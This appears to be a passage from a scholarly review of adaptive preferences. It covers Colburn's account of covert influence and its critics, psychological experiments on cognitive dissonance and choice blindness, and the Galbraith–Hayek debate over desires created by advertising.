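For Colburn, autonomy consists in "deciding for oneself what is valuable" and living accordingly. Deciding for oneself has two conditions. The endorsement condition is that the person would judge what they pursue to be valuable if they thought about it. A gifted pianist who is also a gifted geneticist may go into cancer research without ever weighing music against medicine and still satisfy this condition. The independence condition is that the person's reflection must be free of influences that would stop it from being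 their own.

Dworkin had a similar second condition. He listed hypnosis, manipulation and subliminal influence as examples of what it rules out, but admitted that he couldn't give a general account of what they have in common. Colburn proposes that they involve covert influence. Spelled out in steps, something influences a preference covertly when:

1. it explains why the person has the preference;
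2. the person doesn't know that it does; and
3. if the person knew, it would no longer be the explanation.

The third step distinguishes covert influence from influence that merely happens to go unnoticed. Someone who learns that they want lunch because their blood sugar is low still wants lunch, and for the same reason, so this influence isn't covert. The fox, by contrast, says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, but he thinks they are sour only because he can't reach them. Colburn argues that the fox couldn't know this and still reject the grapes for being sour.

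Colburn explains why this matters by comparing how people explain what they do with how others would explain it. He might say that he plays the harp because it is worth playing well, and someone else explaining his hobby would normally give the same reason. But someone explaining why a woman joined a cult after being brainwashed would disregard her claim to have seen the light. Because her own reasons play no part in the real explanation, Colburn thinks she hasn't decided for herself.

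Colburn concludes that adaptation is always covert and character planning never is. He notes that a planner might let an expert use covert methods on him, but the decision to do so would still be open. Planning can then support autonomy, as long as the person would endorse the character they are aiming at.

The slave who trains himself not to want freedom also knows exactly why he is doing it, so he passes Colburn's test. Colburn seems aware of this, since he says that planning can support autonomy but need not, refers readers to Zimmerman on self-abnegation, and leaves open whether freedom from covert influence is enough for independence. A desire may therefore need more than freedom from covert influence to be one's own.

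### The fox who learns why he dislikes grapes

A harder case for Colburn is a fox who learns why he dislikes grapes. Suppose an owl tells the fox that he stopped liking grapes only because he couldn't reach them. The fox believes the owl but still dislikes grapes.

Colburn discusses a parallel case in which a filmgoer learns that subliminal advertising gave her a desire for ice cream. Either she can give other reasons for wanting it, or she repudiates the desire and it becomes an unwanted craving. In both cases, he says, the explanation of her preference has changed. By analogy, the fox might say that grapes give him a stomach ache anyway, or he might come to see his dislike as a kind of affliction. But he might do neither, and instead try a grape, spit it out, and say that he just doesn't like them any more and doesn't mind.

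Colburn's argument works well if what changed was the fox's belief about these grapes. The owl has then given him a good reason to abandon that belief, because the height of a vine is no evidence of how its fruit tastes. But Elster called this kind of change rationalization and distinguished it from sour grapes proper.

If the fox's taste changed, he has no belief to abandon. People who dislike oysters because oysters once made them ill usually know the cause, and knowing it doesn't bring the liking back. The illness still explains their dislike, so its influence was never covert in Colburn's sense. The fox's dislike could be like that. Bovens draws a similar contrast in *Self-Management*. He finds deliberate changes of taste much more innocent, at first sight, than deliberate changes of belief, because we seem to be kidding ourselves when we change our beliefs at will. Covert influence thus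 fits the self-deceived fox of the fable better than it fits the purer case of an adaptive preference, a fox who knows that the grapes are sweet and has stopped wanting them.

Colburn might reply that the fox's taste could never have changed if he had known what was happening. This could be true, since it may be hard to soothe oneself with a trick one can see through. But the reply concerns how the dislike arose, and the fox already has the dislike when the owl arrives. Bruckner complains that Colburn ignores this distinction between why a preference forms and why it is kept. The fox's dislike began because the vine was too high, and nothing he learns now can change that. Habit alone may sustain the dislike today, and the fox can know this without losing it.

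Bruckner's main objection is that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with covertly influenced preferences. He suspects Colburn of confusing two kinds of reason, those that cause a preference and those that justify it. A fox who can't reach the grapes may discover that he loves raspberries. The height of the vine caused the discovery, but the flavour of raspberries justifies the preference, even if the fox never learns of the cause.

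One way to repair Colburn's account is to count a covertly influenced preference as defective only if the person would repudiate it on learning its cause. Bruckner thinks Colburn has some sympathy with this addition, partly because of Colburn's comments on a draft of the reply. With the addition, the preference of the fox who doesn't mind its cause is not defective. But the repaired account is close to Bruckner's own test and shares its problem. It doesn't count the obedient wife's preference as defective, because she wouldn't repudiate her obedience if she learned where it came from.

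The original version handles her case no better. Colburn can object to her wish to be obedient only if its real explanation has to stay hidden from her. Some people abandon such a wish once they see that they acquired it because they had no alternative. Others say openly, even proudly, that they were raised to be obedient, and their upbringing still explains the wish even though they know about it.

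Bruckner also reports an anonymous referee's point that people can adjust their preferences to their options without any covert influence. He suggests reading Colburn charitably, as explaining what is wrong with some of the preferences people form by adjusting to their options. This seems the most defensible version of Colburn's view, but it gives up the claim that adaptation is always covert, and with it the clear distinction Colburn wanted to draw between adaptation and planning.

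### Nussbaum, Dorsey and Mitchell on whether adaptation is the problem

In 2001, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave two reasons for doubting that Elster had identified the right problem. The first is that much adaptation is sensible. A child who longs to live on the moon usually loses the wish eventually, without planning to or noticing. Nobody thinks an adult would be more autonomous for having kept it. Breakey similarly observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences altogether.

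Second, many deprived people, unlike the fox, never wanted what they lack. In a village where no girl has ever gone to school, a girl may grow up without ever thinking of going. She has no frustrated desire to get rid of, and no earlier ranking to compare with her present one, so Elster's definition doesn't apply to her. Yet her indifference to school seems at least as worrying as the fox's indifference to grapes.

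Nussbaum looks instead at what people have to go without. Her political theory rests on a list of central human capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and points out that the list includes many functions that people throughout history have preferred not to grant to women. Her argument applies to the girl in the village. But if the girl's indifference is a bad basis for policy because education is important, it no longer matters whether the indifference is adaptive. The judgment depends on the list, whereas Elster had tried to judge desires without one.

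*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) reports that Dale Dorsey called adaptive preferences a red herring in 2017, arguing that if they are problematic at all, something other than the adaptation makes them so. Two men, for example, might be content with a diet that is making them ill. One has adapted to being poor, while the other is rich and has never liked anything but white bread. If the first man's diet is bad for him because illness is bad, so is the second man's, even though his preference isn't adaptive. The 2021 article disagrees with Dorsey and gives its own psychological and semantic account of why adaptive preferences are irrational, but concedes that philosophers are nowhere near a consensus.

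Elster could perhaps give a simpler reply, that adaptation makes a preference poor evidence, whether or not it makes the preference bad. If the poor man would have become content with almost any diet, we can learn very little about this one from his contentment. The rich man's contentment at least depends on the bread, since he would complain if his cook served him anything else. This reply supports Elster's original complaint against utilitarianism, though it doesn't show that the poor man is irrational or that his preference isn't his own.

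The same issue affects health policy. People who have never had an illness or disability tend to rate it as worse than people who have it do, a gap known as the disability paradox. Mitchell (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences*, attributes the paradox mostly to hedonic adaptation, the tendency to get used to one's condition fairly quickly, whether good or bad.

Health economists often score a year of life on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). If the public scores life with some condition at 0.5 and patients score it at 0.8, what a health service will pay for depends heavily on whose score it uses.

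| Treatment, with effects lasting ten years | Gain by the public's score | Gain by the patients' score |
|---|---|---|
| Curing the condition | 5 | 2 |
| Saving the life of someone who has it, without curing it | 5 | 8 |

If we dismiss the score patients give their own health as sour grapes, we raise the value of curing them and lower the value of keeping them alive. Polly Mitchell argues that we have no right to dismiss it, because none of the main accounts of adaptive preferences implies that patients who have adapted are irrational. She therefore distinguishes "adapted" preferences from "adaptive" ones, and sees much of how patients adapt as the ordinary human ability to respond to a changed environment.

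Some patients probably fit Elster's definition, for example if they stop wanting to walk because they can't, without noticing the change. But a high score needn't mean that any preference has changed. A patient can rate their life at 0.8 and still want the cure, in which case only their satisfaction has adapted.

Later writers on disability have mostly supported Mitchell's caution. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that blanket claims about disabled people's distorted judgment fail whether one treats adaptive preferences as a failure of autonomy or as a threat to well-being. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's own interests from those that are an unreliable guide to just policy. She holds that both lack autonomy but only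 the first are irrational. For example, a wheelchair user who no longer cares about getting into a town hall with steps may be right not to let it bother her, but the council still can't cite her indifference as a reason not to build a ramp.

Begon's distinction also helps clarify the slave's case. Giving up the wish for freedom may have been the most rational thing he could do for himself, but his contentment would still not justify slavery.

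### How the criteria classify four cases

The table applies the criteria to a fox and three people. The fox loses his taste for grapes without noticing, though he still likes other sweet fruit. He later learns why and doesn't mind. The ruined merchant deliberately learns to enjoy a simple life, and the slave deliberately gets rid of his wish for freedom. The obedient wife unknowingly suppresses her dislike of washing dishes because she wants to be obedient. "Suspect" means the criterion gives us a reason to discount the preference.

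| What makes a preference suspect | Fox | Merchant | Slave | Obedient wife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has causes (Elster, read literally) | Suspect | Suspect | Suspect | Suspect |
| It changed unconsciously (Elster) | Suspect | Acceptable | Acceptable | Suspect |
| No second-order desire shaped it (Elster) | Suspect | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| It doesn't fit the person's reasons (Bovens) | Suspect | Acceptable | Acceptable, if he has changed his reasons too | Suspect, if she still minds similar chores |
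| The person wouldn't endorse it on reflection (Bruckner) | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable, if he stands by it | Acceptable, if she stands by it |
| Its explanation has to stay hidden (Colburn) | Suspect according to Colburn, but acceptable if knowing the cause makes no difference | Acceptable | Acceptable | Suspect, if her wish to obey depends on not knowing its source |
| The person lacks a central capability (Nussbaum) | Acceptable | Acceptable, if he is only poorer | Suspect | Suspect, if she has no real choice |

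Only Nussbaum's criterion clearly separates the merchant from the slave, and it does so based on what the slave lacks rather than how his desires changed. Colburn's entry for the fox depends on whether a dislike like the fox's can last only while the person doesn't know its cause, which is a question about psychology that no definition can settle. To test this, an experimenter would have to produce such a dislike, tell people what had caused it, and then ask them whether they still felt it.

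## Experiments on whether people devalue what they cannot have without noticing (1956 to the present)

Psychologists have been trying to produce dislikes like the fox's since 1956, a generation before Elster wrote about them. Most of their experiments test only one or two parts of his definition, such as whether the option has to be out of reach or whether people notice the change, so we have to combine evidence from different experiments.

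### Brehm's appliances

In 1956 the American psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate eight appliances. As payment for taking part, each woman could then choose one of two appliances she had rated almost equally. When the women rated everything again, they rated the appliance they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. Psychologists call this "spreading". Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues explain in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (2001) that dissonance theorists attribute it to the discomfort of making a choice that doesn't follow from one's own ratings.

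In Brehm's experiment, a woman who picks the toaster loses the coffee maker only because she turned it down, whereas the fox never had a choice. The experiment therefore tests whether dissonance can change preferences at all, which Elster's account requires, but not whether people lose interest in things that circumstances put out of reach.

For about fifty years most psychologists accepted that spreading showed a change in preference. Then Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that it could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose 100 women each rate a toaster and a coffee maker at 6. These ratings are imprecise. Half the women actually like the toaster slightly more, at 6.5 against 5.5, and the other half like the coffee maker more by the same amount. When they have to choose, 80 of them pick the appliance they prefer. If all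 the women then rate both again, accurately this time, the chosen appliances will average 6.3 and the rejected ones 5.7. The gap of 0.6 appears only because the first ratings missed differences that influenced the women's choices.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that the mathematical proof behind this criticism is wrong as stated, although a more limited version holds. The appliance example doesn't depend on the general proof, so the problem remains for any experiment in which people choose according to existing preferences.

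One solution is to make people choose blindly. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), participants rated holiday destinations before and after a choice that their existing preferences couldn't have guided. Their ratings still shifted in favour of the destinations they believed they had chosen. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), pooled experiments designed to avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* describes seven experiments in which the effect seems to appear even in infants too young to talk. The 189 infants came to avoid an object after choosing a different one. Infants presumably have no desires about what to desire, so this can't be character planning.

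But the effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Does choice change preferences?* reports a large preregistered experiment, in which economists committed to their analysis in advance. They used lotteries with real money, in effect randomized which one people chose first, and found no sign that choosing a lottery made people like it more. This may be because a lottery consists of a few stated sums and probabilities, whereas someone who has chosen Greece over Thailand can always think of another good thing about Greece. The economists limit their conclusion to decisions about risk.

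The holiday experiments included a condition that resembles the fox's situation more closely. For some pairs, a computer made the decision, and the participants' ratings didn't shift. In a later experiment, according to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, participants still rated the chosen destinations more highly after three years, but only if they had made the choice themselves.

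This is awkward for Elster, because if people devalue an option only when they have rejected it themselves, we can infer little from studies of dissonance after a choice about villagers who never had one. But the computer didn't deprive anyone of a holiday they had longed for. The destinations in a pair were about equally attractive and nobody was going to either, so participants had hardly any frustration to relieve.

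### A large replication of a different dissonance experiment

Elster took his mechanism from dissonance theory, so tests of that theory in other settings bear on his account. Researchers most often study dissonance by having people argue for something they oppose. In a typical experiment, students write in favour of higher tuition fees. Some are reminded that they are free to refuse, while others are told to write. Those who feel free have no excuse for what they wrote, so according to the theory they should feel more dissonance and move further towards the position they defended.

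Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and after exclusions had usable data from 3,822 of them. They based their design on a 1983 experiment with 30 participants, which had reported a difference of 2.4 standard deviations between the groups. The new experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. Participants who were told they could refuse felt freer to refuse, but their attitudes did not differ significantly from those of participants who were simply told to write. This was true both of their attitudes after the essay and of how much those attitudes had changed since an earlier survey.

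However, people who had argued for the policy they opposed ended up more favourable to it than people who had written about something else. Writing the arguments may have persuaded them even if they felt no discomfort. Sleegers and colleagues (2024) reply to critics in *When replication fails* that their result does not disprove dissonance theory as a whole.

That seems right, and Elster's account may not need this particular prediction. The fox isn't responsible for the height of the vine, so a version of dissonance theory that requires free choice would never have applied to him. But if people can come round to a position just by thinking of arguments for it, the fox may have talked himself out of wanting grapes without any drive to relieve dissonance. An experimenter who sees only that a preference has changed can't tell whether it changed through such a drive or through the arguments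 alone.

### Elections, tuition fees and other things outside people's control

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, came closer to the fable by studying outcomes that people couldn't choose. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they approached 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university in California. Each person read a prediction of the result attributed to a group of experts with an excellent record. The five versions ranged from a clear victory for Al Gore to a clear victory for George W. Bush. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

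Republicans rated Bush lower when he seemed less likely to win, and Democrats did the same with Gore. Republicans also rated Gore higher when he seemed more likely to win, which Kay and his colleagues call a "sweet lemon". Democrats also tended to rate Bush higher when he seemed more likely to win, but the trend was weak and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

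In the second study, the researchers told 203 students that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a very large or very small rise or cut in tuition fees at Stanford. Students rated a large change as more desirable the more likely it seemed, even if it was a rise. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of a small change. Kay and colleagues also describe a 1982 study by Tom Pyszczynski, in which people who thought they had little chance of winning a lottery found the prize less attractive, but only if it was large.

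This is some of the best evidence for sour grapes. The researchers randomly assigned what each person read, which avoids the flaw in Brehm's design. The students hadn't tried to lower their fees and failed, so hurt pride can't fully explain their reaction, as it might the fox's. People adjusted only when they cared about the outcome, which fits the idea that they were relieving frustration.

The results also conflict with some of Elster's claims. He associated character planning with upgrading what one can get, and sour grapes with downgrading what one can't. Here people did both while filling in a short questionnaire, which left little time for deliberate planning. In 1992, Elster and the economist George Loewenstein had also suggested that people dread a bad event more as it becomes more likely. The students facing a large rise in fees showed the opposite pattern.

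Students still rated a cut in fees above a rise, however likely each was. As far as we can judge from averages over different students, their preferences shifted towards what they expected but didn't overshoot and reverse, so they would pass Elster's preference-reversal test.

These studies have several limitations. Each person gave ratings only once, so the researchers inferred changes in ratings by comparing people who had read different versions. An option with a 20 per cent chance is also still possible. When the researchers asked 183 other students to rate the likelihood of the change in fees on a nine-point scale, the averages were 4.3, 4.6 and 6.0 for the three probabilities, so the students who read "20 per cent" evidently thought it could still happen. Some of the changes in ratings may also have reflected changes in beliefs rather than tastes. Democrats who read that most voters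 were about to choose Bush might have suspected that he had merits they had missed, and Kay and colleagues acknowledge that their election study couldn't separate the effect of likelihood from that of popularity.

### What happens when the change becomes real

Earlier surveys had found that voters whose candidate lost came to think better of the winner and worse of the loser. But newspapers also cover a new president differently, and the winner may behave well, so it is hard to tell what changed the voters' minds.

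*Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reduces this problem by looking at a much shorter period. It describes three field studies, one of them preregistered, of San Franciscans facing a ban on plastic water bottles, Ontarians facing a smoking ban, and Americans awaiting Donald Trump's presidency. In each study, people rationalized the new situation more in the days after it began than in the days before. They already knew it was coming, so the increase probably came from its taking effect rather than from new information.

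Smokers in Ontario actually lost an option, so this is a better test of that part of Elster's definition than a prediction on a questionnaire. But a smoker can decide that the ban is reasonable and still want a cigarette just as much. To show sour grapes, researchers would have to find that the wish to smoke in the forbidden places had weakened too.

### Reactance

People sometimes react in the opposite way. Brehm, whose appliance experiment began this research, later developed the theory of reactance, according to which people who lose a freedom, or fear losing it, want it more. Elster's boy who wants forbidden wine is an example. Elster left open when to expect this reaction and when to expect sour grapes, and experiments might answer that question.

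Kay and colleagues found no sign of reactance in either study. People who wanted Gore to win didn't want it more after reading that he would probably lose. But the students had only read about a committee's likely decision on fees, and the voters about the likely result of an election, and people have less reason to resent a forecast than a ban.

Whether the loss seems final may also matter. A teenager who thinks her parents might still give in and let her go to a party has a reason to keep wanting to go and to make a fuss. Once the party is over, wanting to go only makes her miserable. This would explain why smokers might resist a ban while politicians are debating it and accept it once it is in force. It would also fit Elster's account, since he thought people adapt to what they believe is impossible.

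But finality can't fully explain rationalization, because people have also rebelled against regimes that seemed permanent. Kay, Jimenez and Jost admit that their results don't show where rationalization stops, and suggest that how badly off people are might matter. They mention Marx and Engels's idea that workers would revolt when they saw they had nothing to lose. If that is right, people in the worst circumstances may be less likely to adapt than people who are moderately badly off, which is almost the opposite of what writers on adaptive preferences usually fear.

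### Devaluing a goal after failing at it

The fox in the fable decides that the grapes are sour after he tries and fails to reach them. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) describes six experiments with 1,304 people in which Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent studied this sequence. In most of the experiments, participants took a practice version of a cognitive test and received randomly assigned good or poor feedback, while in one the feedback was about their academic performance. Participants then predicted how they would feel if they did very well in future.

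Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* describes research in Norway and the United States that tested whether failure makes success look better, as in "the grass is always greener," or worse, as in the fable of the sour grapes. Failure made success look worse, in that people who had received poor feedback expected to be less happy about a top score than people who had received good feedback did.

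The researchers also gave participants a top score. Those who had done badly in practice were about as happy with it as everyone else, so they had underestimated how good success would feel.

This seems closer to what Elster called rationalization than to sour grapes. The participants seem to have acquired a false belief about how much they would enjoy a top score, while their capacity to enjoy it stayed the same. But Elster also said that in sour grapes the desire should return when the option becomes available again, so perhaps their interest in doing well faded and then came back with the good news. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to measure how much people wanted a top score just before they got one, not only how happy they expected to be.

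The design also can't separate frustration from pride, because poor feedback is embarrassing as well as making a high score seem less likely. Researchers could tell half the participants that they had failed and the other half that the test had been cancelled. If only those who had been told they failed lost interest, this would support the view in *The Politics of Sour Grapes* that pride is the motive.

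### Patients who forgot what they had chosen

None of these experiments shows that people fail to notice the change. Lieberman and colleagues approached the question through memory, studying 12 patients with anterograde amnesia, which makes it very hard to form new conscious memories, and 12 other people of similar age. Each participant ranked 15 small art prints from most to least liked, and later chose between the pair they had ranked 4th and 10th and the pair they had ranked 6th and 12th. After another task, they ranked all the prints again.

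| Group | Average change in rank of the chosen prints | Average change in rank of the rejected prints | Total spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with amnesia | 1.13 places up | 1.20 places down | 2.33 |
| Comparison group | 0.86 places up | 1.12 places down | 1.98 |

The patients changed their rankings as much as the comparison group did, although they couldn't remember their choices. Both groups were bad at picking out the four prints from the set of 15. When they recognized a print, the comparison group correctly said whether they had chosen or rejected it 91 per cent of the time, while the patients were right 44 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

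In another experiment, with 32 Harvard students, half had to count low-pitched tones while they chose and re-ranked the prints. This left them less attention to think about the choice, and they later recognized about half as many prints as the other students. Their rankings still spread by about the same amount, 1.35 places against 1.32 for the others.

Lieberman and colleagues begin with Aesop's fox and conclude that he might still dislike the grapes after forgetting he couldn't reach them. If so, his dislike doesn't depend on a continuing need to avoid disappointment, and Elster may have been too confident that it would go away once the grapes were in reach.

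The flaw that Chen and Risen later described seriously affects this experiment. When a patient chooses a pair of prints, his choice and his second ranking both partly reflect which prints he likes, so they can agree even if he doesn't remember choosing. The researchers found spreading in both patients and healthy people, but we should expect that even if nobody's preferences had changed.

They also asked participants to rank a second set of prints twice without choosing among them, and found no spreading there. But this doesn't solve the problem, because they labeled prints in the second set "chosen" or "rejected" if they had the same ranks as the prints the person had chosen or rejected in the first set. The labels therefore gave no information about which prints in the second set the person preferred.

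*Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (2017) reports the opposite result: preferences changed only for items that people correctly remembered choosing or rejecting. This doesn't rule out a change that people fail to notice, because someone can remember a choice without noticing its effect. A woman may remember turning down a coffee maker and not know that this is why she now finds it ugly. Someone could also notice the effect and later forget the choice. Lieberman and colleagues allow that their patients may have changed their minds while choosing, when they still knew what they were doing. Neither study therefore settles Elster's claim that the change happens without people noticing.

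### Choice blindness

Another group of experiments provides better evidence that people can fail to notice. In the original experiment on choice blindness, published in 2005, students looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and said which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. On some trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the other one. According to UCF's *Thinking and Intelligence*, a psychology textbook, the researchers tested 120 students, who detected 13 per cent of the switches immediately. They detected about 10 per cent more later, when they began to suspect a mistake after justifying the switched face. In the remaining cases, people explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

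Johansson and colleagues (2013) found that giving participants the photograph of a face they had rejected, as if they had chosen it, affected their later choices and ratings of the faces. They presented this as an answer to Chen and Risen, because the participants' original preferences would have pushed them the other way.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, applied the method to opinions. At Lund University in Sweden, 140 people used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements about schools, health care and the environment. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter, but the tablet had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale. All the participants had to read the answers back, and half also had to explain them. They could correct any answer that looked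 wrong, and they corrected 48 per cent of the altered ones.

When people accepted an altered answer, their later opinions moved towards it. A few minutes afterwards, 73 per cent of these opinions were on the opposite side of the scale from where they had started, and a week later 41 per cent still were. For unaltered answers, the figures were 11 and 12 per cent. The shift was larger when people had to explain the false answer. The researchers repeated the experiment with 232 people and got similar figures of 67 per cent after a few minutes and 47 per cent after a week.

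These percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because people tended to correct the answers they were confident about and accept changes to the ones they were unsure of. The fairest comparison is between all the altered answers, corrected or not, and all the unaltered ones, because the tablet altered answers at random. On that comparison, opinions initially moved about 12 or 13 points further on a 100-point scale. After a week the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. People's opinions still changed on subjects they had heard argued about for years, and the change lasted longer than in an earlier study of faces, where the effect had gone after a week.

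People may also notice more than they say. In three experiments reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that participants were more likely to report a switch when they had been given reasons to think the experimenter was careless. Some participants in earlier studies may therefore have noticed that something was wrong but said nothing because they trusted the researcher or wanted to be polite. Or an experimenter who seems unreliable may make people check more carefully. Either way, the low detection rates partly reflect participants' trust in the experimenter.

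The participants who really took the altered answer for their own are a good example of an unnoticed change, because they believed they had held that opinion all along. But nothing had become unavailable to them, and they had no frustration to relieve. Their opinions also changed with help from a deceptive tablet, whereas the fox's desire changes through a process of the fox's own.

These experiments don't test Colburn's idea of covert influence, because Strandberg and colleagues told participants about the altered answers only after the final survey. They would have needed to ask for one more rating after that to learn whether the new opinions survived once people knew where they came from.

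### Whether a lasting desire can change in this way

The table compares the experiments that come closest to Elster's definition.

| Experiment | Was something out of reach? | What people reported | Could they have noticed the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday destinations (PsyPost) | Only hypothetically, and by their own choice | How desirable each destination was, up to three years later | Unknown |
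| Elections and fees (Kay and colleagues) | It became less likely | How desirable an outcome would be, measured once | Unknown |
| Bans and a new president (*Inaugurating Rationalization*) | Yes | Their view of the new situation, within days | Unknown |
| Failure on a test (Pedersen) | It seemed less likely | How happy success would make them | Unknown |
| Altered opinions (Strandberg and colleagues) | No | How far they agreed with a policy, up to a week later | Probably not, if they believed the altered answer |

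Only one experiment in the table shows people failing to notice a change, and in that experiment nothing was out of reach. The others leave open whether the participants noticed. Elster's account depends on the inference, which is a reasonable one, that people who can fail to notice a changed opinion can also fail to notice a desire fading.

The larger gap is that a lower rating may not mean a weaker desire. Someone who rates a job at 4 instead of 7 may want it less, or may only describe it differently because they don't expect to get it. To find out, we would have to see what they do when the job becomes available. If they apply as soon as there is a vacancy, they haven't lost the desire in the sense that worried Elster. The villagers and mill workers in his argument had stopped hoping for something over years or generations, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon can show only that the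 first step of that process is possible.

A college that admits applicants by lottery could provide a better test, because those turned away would be no less keen or able than those admitted. Before the draw, researchers could ask applicants how much they wanted a place and what they would give up for one. A year later, they could ask again and have people recall their first answers. If the unlucky applicants now wanted a place much less, and wrongly remembered never having wanted it much, this would be good evidence of a change they hadn't noticed.

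The college could then offer some of them a place. If they accepted eagerly, Elster would be right that such desires return when the option becomes available again. If they declined, the researchers could explain how the disappointment seemed to have affected them and ask whether they still didn't want to go. Some applicants would probably say they had deliberately taught themselves to value something else. The researchers could compare them with those who had adapted without noticing, and see whether the second group had adapted more than they needed to, as Elster's conjecture about overshooting predicts.

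## Where desires instilled by another person belong (1958–2020)

Suppose the college had wanted the unlucky applicants to lose interest. It could have sent them a year's worth of articles about lonely students and useless degrees, and by the end few might still have wanted a place. The college would have planned this change, but the applicants would know no more about it than those whose interest had faded by itself.

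Elster's contrast between character planning and sour grapes depends on whether the person who changes intended to change. The applicants didn't, so, like the fox, they didn't choose their new preference. The college intended the change and acted rather like a character planner working on someone else's character. Elster called this manipulation and condemned it. But teachers, parents and friends also change what people want on purpose, usually without wronging anyone. Elster thought of autonomy as whatever remains after excluding the distortions, and we can't use that idea to decide which of these influences to exclude.

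### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists had already argued about whether desires count if the people who profit from satisfying them also created them. In *The Affluent Society* (1958, 1998 edition), the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the usual case for producing more, that people still want more, fails if production creates the wants. He imagined a man whom demons give a passion every morning for silk shirts, kitchenware or chamber pots. If the man can't help it, we should applaud his search for the goods. But if he raised the demons himself, and they get worse the harder he tries to satisfy them, getting rid of some demons may be a better solution than getting more goods.

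Galbraith thought production creates wants in two ways. People want what they see their neighbours have, and producers pay for advertising, whose main function he thought was to create new desires. He called this the dependence effect and concluded that such wants can't be urgent, since a hungry man wants food without any advertising.

Suppose people want 100 things and have 90 of them. After a year of advertising and hard work, they want 110 and have 100. They still lack ten things, so on Galbraith's reasoning they may be no better off. If we count satisfied wants instead, as Brian Barry suggested in his review of Elster, they are better off by ten. Galbraith therefore has to show that the ten new wants deserve less weight because of where they came from.

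Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, denied this in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that people learn nearly all their wants from others, except perhaps those for food, shelter and sex. But he pointed out that this is also true of literature. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, and Hayek had learned his own taste for Jane Austen from others. Schools deliberately teach children to like literature, and even employ writers to do it. Hayek argued that if wants were worthless whenever their suppliers had created them, literature would be worthless too.

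Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He thought no producer could, because each is only one influence among many and consumers learn from one another as well as from advertisements.

His example of literature is convincing, but it fits poorly with the concession. If a teacher determined her pupils' taste in poetry, the poems would be no worse, but we could learn less from the pupils' enthusiasm, since they would have been just as enthusiastic about anything else she chose. So Galbraith may have been right that contrived wants are poor evidence of what people need, but wrong to conclude that the goods are unimportant.

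Hayek also set a high standard by asking whether producers can *determine* wants. By this standard, an advertiser who raises the number of people wanting a product from 10 in 100 to 30 has not determined anyone's wants, even though 20 more people want it because of him. Hayek's reassurance about competing influences doesn't apply to a persuader who faces no competition, such as the leader of an isolated sect.

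### Advertising that people don't see through

In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), the British philosopher Roger Crisp worried less about how many influences people face than about whether they know what is influencing them. Colburn took the filmgoer who craves ice cream from Crisp's example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements during a film. The audience think they want ice cream because it is delicious.

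Crisp thought much ordinary advertising works similarly. In an example that Colburn quotes, a woman buys a brand of cosmetics called Pongo Peach and says she wants to look good, but the advertisements have in fact linked the brand with her unconscious desire for adventure. Crisp asked whether anyone would buy it if the advertisement openly told adventurous people to use this brand of make-up. He thought that message would be ridiculous, so the advertiser has to hide it.

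Crisp was answering the philosopher Robert Arrington, who had defended most advertising. According to course notes on Arrington's "Advertising and Behavior Control", he distinguished undermining people's autonomy from deceiving them, since marketing to young children, for example, can undermine their autonomy without deceiving them. Crisp concluded that persuasive advertising does override autonomy, because it causes desires in a way that removes the possibility of decision.

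That seems too strong. The filmgoer can still decide not to buy an ice cream. She had no chance to decide whether to *want* one, but people rarely have that chance with any desire, including those that nobody instilled. Persuasive advertising also probably doesn't always fail once people see how it works. Plenty of people know that perfume advertisements sell romance, find this a bit silly, and still enjoy the perfume more because of them.

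### Whether the person would have resisted

In 1991 the American philosopher John Christman suggested testing a desire by asking whether people would have resisted the process that produced it, rather than what happens to the desire when they learn its cause. On his view, a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had. They must also be reasonably clear-headed, so a lack of resistance doesn't count if it comes from self-deception or from something that prevents them from reflecting.

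This handles the cinema example well. A filmgoer who would have walked out if she had learned about the hidden frames has a desire that isn't her own, even if she still craves ice cream afterwards. Someone taking a class in classical music, by contrast, can watch their taste change and be pleased about it.

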